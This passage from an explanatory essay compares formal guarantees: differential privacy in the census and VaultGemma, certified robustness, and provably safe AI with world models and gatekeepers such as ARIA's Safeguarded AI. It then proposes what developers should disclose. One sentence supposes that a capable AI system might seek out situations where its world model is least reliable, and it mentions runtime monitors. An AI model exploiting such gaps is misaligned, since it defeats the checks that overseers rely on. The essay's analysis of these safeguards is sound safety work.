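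Defining the harm may be harder than choosing the number. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could substitute something measurable, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the measure may find ones that defeat its purpose. The census guarantee had a milder version of this problem because it covered single records, not whole families.

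### What has been built

Some narrow systems already have proofs of this general kind. In the American military research programme HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Those proofs showed that software met precise specifications, which is much easier than proving that an AI system will not harm anyone.

The most prominent effort to go further is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal verification, citing faster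 AI progress. The programme also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so it concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its goals still include convincing demonstrations on important real systems. One team it funds is studying pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. No developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have offered the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

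Neural network verification has become an organised field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams tested their verifiers on 25 sets of problems, using standard formats and hardware of equal cost.

### The argument over world models

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, raises the central objection to world models, which is that someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would prefer developers to spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. The talk also calls models with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. Hu and colleagues have since certified a network with two billion parameters, but they designed it so that a simple bound would hold, and the property they proved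 concerns small changes to images.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had proved that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

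Safety is even harder to prove in biology, where advocates have suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. The essay argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reply published with the essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as a machine that cannot make certain listed pathogens. That machine would be much more feasible, but its guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

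Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in several ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty. It can also allow for a set of possible human behaviours, with the verifier checking every one, so nobody has to predict what a particular person will do. If the model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a plan verified as safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − w)ⁿ. If w is one in 1,000, this lower bound is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99 per cent would require w to be about one in 100,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of w, and a capable AI system might seek out the unusual situations where the model is least reliable.

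Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies on testing assumes that conditions in use will resemble the tests, often without writing that down. In the car example, a reviewer could have read the assumption about braking and asked about the lorry.

They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing because the system's own model might be encoded in billions of parameters, where no human reviewer could check it.

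### Where the comparison breaks

The census theorem did not need a world model, because its probabilities came only from the noise the Bureau added. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in every possible world above even the best world models, and differential privacy is one such specification. They doubt anyone could achieve the same for social phenomena.

| Guarantee | What the proof covers | What it takes for granted |
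|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Every dataset and every attacker | The software adds the right noise |
| Certified robustness | One input, and every change to it within the radius | The deployed network calculates what the verifier assumed |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Everything the world model allows | The world model leaves out nothing important |

Differential privacy achieves this breadth by guaranteeing less. As the landlord example showed, it does not limit the harm itself. The theorem holds even if the Bureau was wrong about the number of real attackers, though the protection may then not have been worth the lost accuracy. The car's safety proof also remains valid if the engineers in the example are wrong about the car ahead, but people may die as a result.

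Once an agency has published a noisy table, no later event can weaken the privacy theorem for that table, although further releases add to the total privacy loss. A safety proof, however, can stop applying if its world model becomes outdated, for example when traffic laws or other drivers' habits change. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs and switch to a simpler backup if an assumption fails. Safety proofs also have no general rule for combining them like the one for adding up privacy losses. Two components that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, so engineers have to prove that the combination is safe.

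Robustness claims are in one respect easier to test than privacy claims, because a single altered image can disprove a certificate. Anyone with the network's weights can search for such an image without the many training runs or planted examples that a privacy audit needs.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems, which weakens the old objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected this. People don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, or even understand the proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm that each step follows.

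The talk *Provably Safe AI* shows what such tools could do for neural networks, using the example of a network that has learned to add numbers. An automated program works out the network's method and rewrites it as ordinary code, and a verifier then proves that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Everyone agrees on what correct addition means, so the specification is not in dispute. The speaker also argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, as they ban medicines that lack them. Such a law would have to define which harms the limits cover.

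A proof that is easy to produce doesn't help with that definition. An AI system could prove in seconds that 18.4 metres is enough in the car example, and the proof would still leave out the lorry. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

AI may help with that examination too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to look for situations in which two proposed specifications give different results. For the car, it might find a case where braking hard protects the passengers but endangers a motorcyclist behind. People would still have to decide which outcome the specification should rank higher, and ARIA's programme lists the question of how to make such choices legitimate among its open problems.

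## What should a developer have to disclose about a formal guarantee?

Outsiders can question the assumptions behind a guarantee only if the developer publishes them. Google published enough about VaultGemma for a careful reader to work out what its ε covers, and the Census Bureau eventually published more about the redistricting data. No law appears to have required either to publish a privacy budget.

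### What the guidance asks for

The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is for people who have to judge claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. It arranges the things a buyer should examine as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The middle covers the correctness of the algorithm, side channels, security, and the accuracy and bias of the results. The base covers the threat model, access to the raw data and how the organisation collects it. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so if a thief copies the raw data, the ε at the top no longer protects anyone.

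Near and Darais consider an ε of 1 or less strong protection in most cases. They note that many organisations have used values up to 20, but that experiments do not always find meaningful privacy at the upper end of this range. They also warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not comparable if their units differ. They hoped the guidelines would lead to a formal standard and certificates that non-experts could rely on.

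NIST published the final version, with more precise wording, in March 2025. Its announcement names the Census Bureau among the organisations that had used differential privacy successfully. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of, banned the Bureau from using the method.

An older proposal asks organisations to publish their choices. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had put the method to use and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which every organisation would state, for each dataset:

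- every path by which one person's data can affect what somebody else sees;
- the unit of privacy;
- the ε for each unit along each path;
- how fast the privacy loss adds up over time;
- the total loss at which the organisation will stop using the data;
- the variant of differential privacy;
- the reasons for all these choices, and how the organisation tested them.

Developers can easily make mistakes when listing the paths through which a system could leak information. For example, an advertising platform might protect the audience counts it shows to advertisers but still leak information through the bills it sends them, a weakness that a researcher exploited in 2010.

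OpenDP, a software project based at Harvard, now runs a voluntary registry of differential privacy deployments with the company Oblivious and other partners. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* lists Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the organisations that have reported their own systems. Editors check whether an entry is complete but do not judge the quality of the system, according to *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a set of NIST slides. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* sorts entries into tiers by how much detail the organisation has given, so a top-tier entry could describe a system with a very weak guarantee.

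The slides planned for NIST to host the registry from about August 2026, but NIST does not appear to have announced a launch.

*A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) expects regulators to use the entries as benchmarks, and the public to ask why one company lacks a protection that similar companies offer. It also notes that engineers already copy their settings from blogs and shared spreadsheets. A registry could worsen this habit. If most entries have an ε between 10 and 20, a new deployment with an ε of 15 looks normal, regardless of what that value allows an attacker to do. A developer's stated reasons for choosing its parameters are therefore as important as the values. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) criticises the best-known earlier list, maintained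 by Desfontaines, for giving the parameters but leaving out much of what a reader needs to understand them.

### What the law requires

Some binding laws affect formal guarantees, although none of the main ones requires a developer to publish ε.

In the European Union, data protection law applies to a model that contains personal data, so developers have good reason to call their models anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, set out the standard for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024. The chance of getting personal data about people in the training data out of the model must be insignificant, whether someone attacks the model directly or only asks it questions. Regulators must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board mentions differential privacy as one relevant safeguard but sets no maximum ε, and it also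 wants to see the results of testing the model against attacks such as membership inference. A developer who cannot document a claim of anonymity may be in breach of the law.

A stated ε is only part of what a developer has to disclose. Suppose an attacker has a one in a billion chance of getting Jessie's phone number from a model that never saw it. If the number appears in one training sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee limits the chance to about 7.5 in a billion. If it appears in seven, the limit is about 1.2 in 1,000. A regulator might well consider 7.5 in a billion insignificant, but would need to know how many sequences contain the number to tell whether that limit applies.

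Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The documentation must describe the training techniques and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, so a developer who uses DP-SGD should record it there. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a standard form for this documentation. The EU's AI Office can demand the full documentation, but the public cannot, and most open-source models are exempt. The European Commission can fine a developer who gives it false information, which would presumably include a false ε.

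The Act also affects claims about safety and robustness. Companies that have signed the code's safety chapter must explain to the AI Office why they consider the risks of their most powerful models acceptable. A company that relied on a safety proof would have to include it in that explanation. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the instructions must state the level of robustness that the provider has tested. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

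The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In 2020 it accused the video service Zoom of advertising "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" while providing weaker protection. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although a test had found it only 53 per cent accurate on general text. Advertising a false ε would be a similar offence, though the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over one. Customers could also be misled by an accurate ε, for example if an advertisement let them believe that a guarantee for sequences protected each person.

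Under such rules, a company takes a bigger legal risk by publishing a precise number than by promising vaguely to respect privacy. Dwork and colleagues expected fear of liability to keep companies vague, which is one reason they called for a law requiring disclosure.

### Eight things to disclose

The disputes over the census and over trained models suggest that developers should disclose more than Dwork and colleagues proposed. Most items on their list describe the guarantee. A buyer also needs to know whether the software met the guarantee and how much doing so reduced accuracy.

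| What to disclose | Who could check it, and with what access |
|---|---|
| **Harm:** what an attacker could do without the protection, with evidence | Outside researchers, using an unprotected release or model; somebody with the confidential data has to score their guesses |
| **Unit:** what counts as one change, and how many units one person can fill | Anyone can read the definition; counting units per person requires the data |
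| **Exclusions:** exact figures, earlier training stages, trial runs | A specialist with a full description of how the data were used |
| **Parameters:** ε and δ, limits on an attacker's success, the total for all releases, and who chose them and why | A specialist can recalculate the numbers from the settings; anyone can judge the reasons |
| **Accounting:** the theorem, the conversion formula and the way the program draws batches | A specialist with the settings and the source code |
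| **Software:** the code, and evidence that this code ran | Reviewers with the code, plus a public log, sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof |
| **Audits:** every attack tried, the access it had, the number of trials and the confidence level | An outside auditor who can plant examples before training |
| **Costs:** errors or lost performance for each affected group | Users with demonstration data, or researchers with the model |

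An outsider with only public access can read the definitions and measure many of the guarantee's drawbacks. They need the developer's help to examine the software and the audits, and without it they have to take the most important facts on trust.

Outsiders may be unable to run published code. The Bureau put the code for its TopDown Algorithm online, but MGGG, a redistricting research group, believes it was the only outside group that worked out how to run the code. A developer should therefore also supply instructions and a small artificial dataset with the expected results.

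Audit results are easier to trust if the developer and the auditor agree on the test before training begins. In a blog post, Dreben argues that conflicting tests of VaultGemma can both be right, because they followed different procedures and nobody had agreed on a standard in advance. For a claim of ε = 2, the parties could agree that an auditor will make 1,000 guesses about planted examples, and that the claim fails if more than 905 are right. Apart from a small allowance for δ, a true claim would fail this test less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer should then publish the result, whether the claim passes or fails. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* recommends using attacks to interpret a guarantee but warns against substituting them for one, so the developer should still report ε when the claim passes.

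The list also applies to other kinds of proof. For a robustness certificate, the main parameter is the radius, and the software entry has to give the numerical precision and the order of operations. For the self-driving car that keeps a gap of 18.4 metres, the parameters include the braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The exclusions should include the case where the car ahead hits something and stops dead.

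### The list applied to two claims

The next table applies the list to the 2020 redistricting data and to VaultGemma. It includes information that the Bureau released after publishing the redistricting data.

| Item | Redistricting data: disclosed | Redistricting data: missing | VaultGemma: disclosed | VaultGemma: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A reconstruction attack on the 2010 tables | A blind trial by outsiders | The risk that a model repeats its training text | An estimate of the harm to people named in the text |
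| Unit | One person or one housing unit | A separate guarantee for families | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | How many sequences one person can fill |
| Exclusions | A list of the exact figures | Their effect on the budget | The use of an existing tokenizer | The privacy cost of trial runs |
| Parameters | Every share of the budget, and the committee that set it | A limit for all releases together | ε, δ, noise, batch size and number of steps | A public process for choosing ε |
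| Accounting | A paper and the code | A paper that names the formula in the code | The way the program draws batches | Nothing obvious for the final run |
| Software | The production code and budget certificates | Proof that this code made the tables | The finished weights | Proof of which program trained them |
| Audits | Attacks by the Bureau's own staff | An outside audit of the production run | A memorisation test on about a million samples | A lower limit on ε |
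| Costs | Demonstration data, error measures and noisy measurements | Comparable figures for swapping | Test scores beside those of other models | Losses for particular groups of people |

If the form required only ε, δ and the privacy unit, both disclosures would look complete. The longer list shows that neither the Bureau nor Google gave outsiders a way to confirm which program ran, and that neither had an outsider audit the real run.

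The Bureau did much better than Google at disclosing how privacy protection reduced accuracy. Demographers could look up the errors for their own county, whereas a patient with a rare disease cannot tell from Google's scores whether private training made VaultGemma worse at answering questions about that disease. Google's guarantee is easier to interpret, because its ε is small enough that the limit it places on an attacker is clear without further calculation.

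The table leaves out timing, which caused much of the anger over the census. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), part of a civil rights coalition that defends the method, notes that the Bureau held many public briefings and invited comments before its final decisions. But the demonstration data at the final settings and the noisy measurements came too late to influence those decisions. A developer should disclose the harm, the unit, the exclusions and the proposed parameters while people can still change them, and should publish the audit results and measured drawbacks with the product.

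### Objections

Developers may object that the list would expose trade secrets. The number of training steps and the size of each batch reveal how much computing power a company used, and the developers of leading models rarely publish such details. They could give the settings, code and training records to a regulator or an auditor who has promised confidentiality. But a company that advertises the guarantee has to publish the harm, the unit, the exclusions and ε, because without them a customer cannot tell what the company is promising.

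The cost of an audit is a weaker objection for large developers. Planting 5,000 sequences in VaultGemma's training data would have changed about 0.00004 per cent of it. A small test can also be cheap, as the audit of Backpropagation Clipping showed. Experts to design the test and review the code would probably cost more than the computing. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model may not be able to afford the experts, but it could use a standard library and disclose which version and settings it used. The library's developers could run the tests once for all their users, since Cebere and colleagues have released their testing tool as free software.

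Disclosure could also help attackers, but publishing only the method and parameters of differential privacy would not, because the guarantee holds even if attackers know them. If an auditor finds a fault, the developer should have time to repair it before the details are published, as is usual for security flaws, although a repair cannot protect people whose data has already leaked through a published table or model. Disclosure can be riskier for a safety proof, because a company that publishes every situation its world model leaves out shows saboteurs which situations to create. The company could show the most dangerous gaps only to a regulator, but it should still tell the public that they exist.

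The census is strong evidence for another worry, that a developer who is open about errors will attract more criticism than one who hides them. Desfontaines writes that the 2020 tables were less accurate than those of 2010 and their errors far more visible, so users could no longer ignore them. The Bureau used swapping, whose errors were hidden, for three censuses, but the government banned differential privacy after one.

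But openness also improved the tables. Kenny and colleagues used the demonstration data to warn the Bureau about errors in congressional districts, and those errors later shrank. Secrecy might have protected the method's reputation, but it would have left mapmakers with the larger errors.

A fairer rule would apply the same list to every method, including those without a formal guarantee. An agency that rounds its tables would have to say which attacks it had tried, how often they succeeded and how far the rounded counts were from the real ones. A developer who trains a model without differential privacy would have to write "none" under parameters and still report its audits and any loss of accuracy. Customers could then compare that entry with VaultGemma's ε of 2, and the developer with a guarantee would no longer be the only one whose figures critics could challenge.
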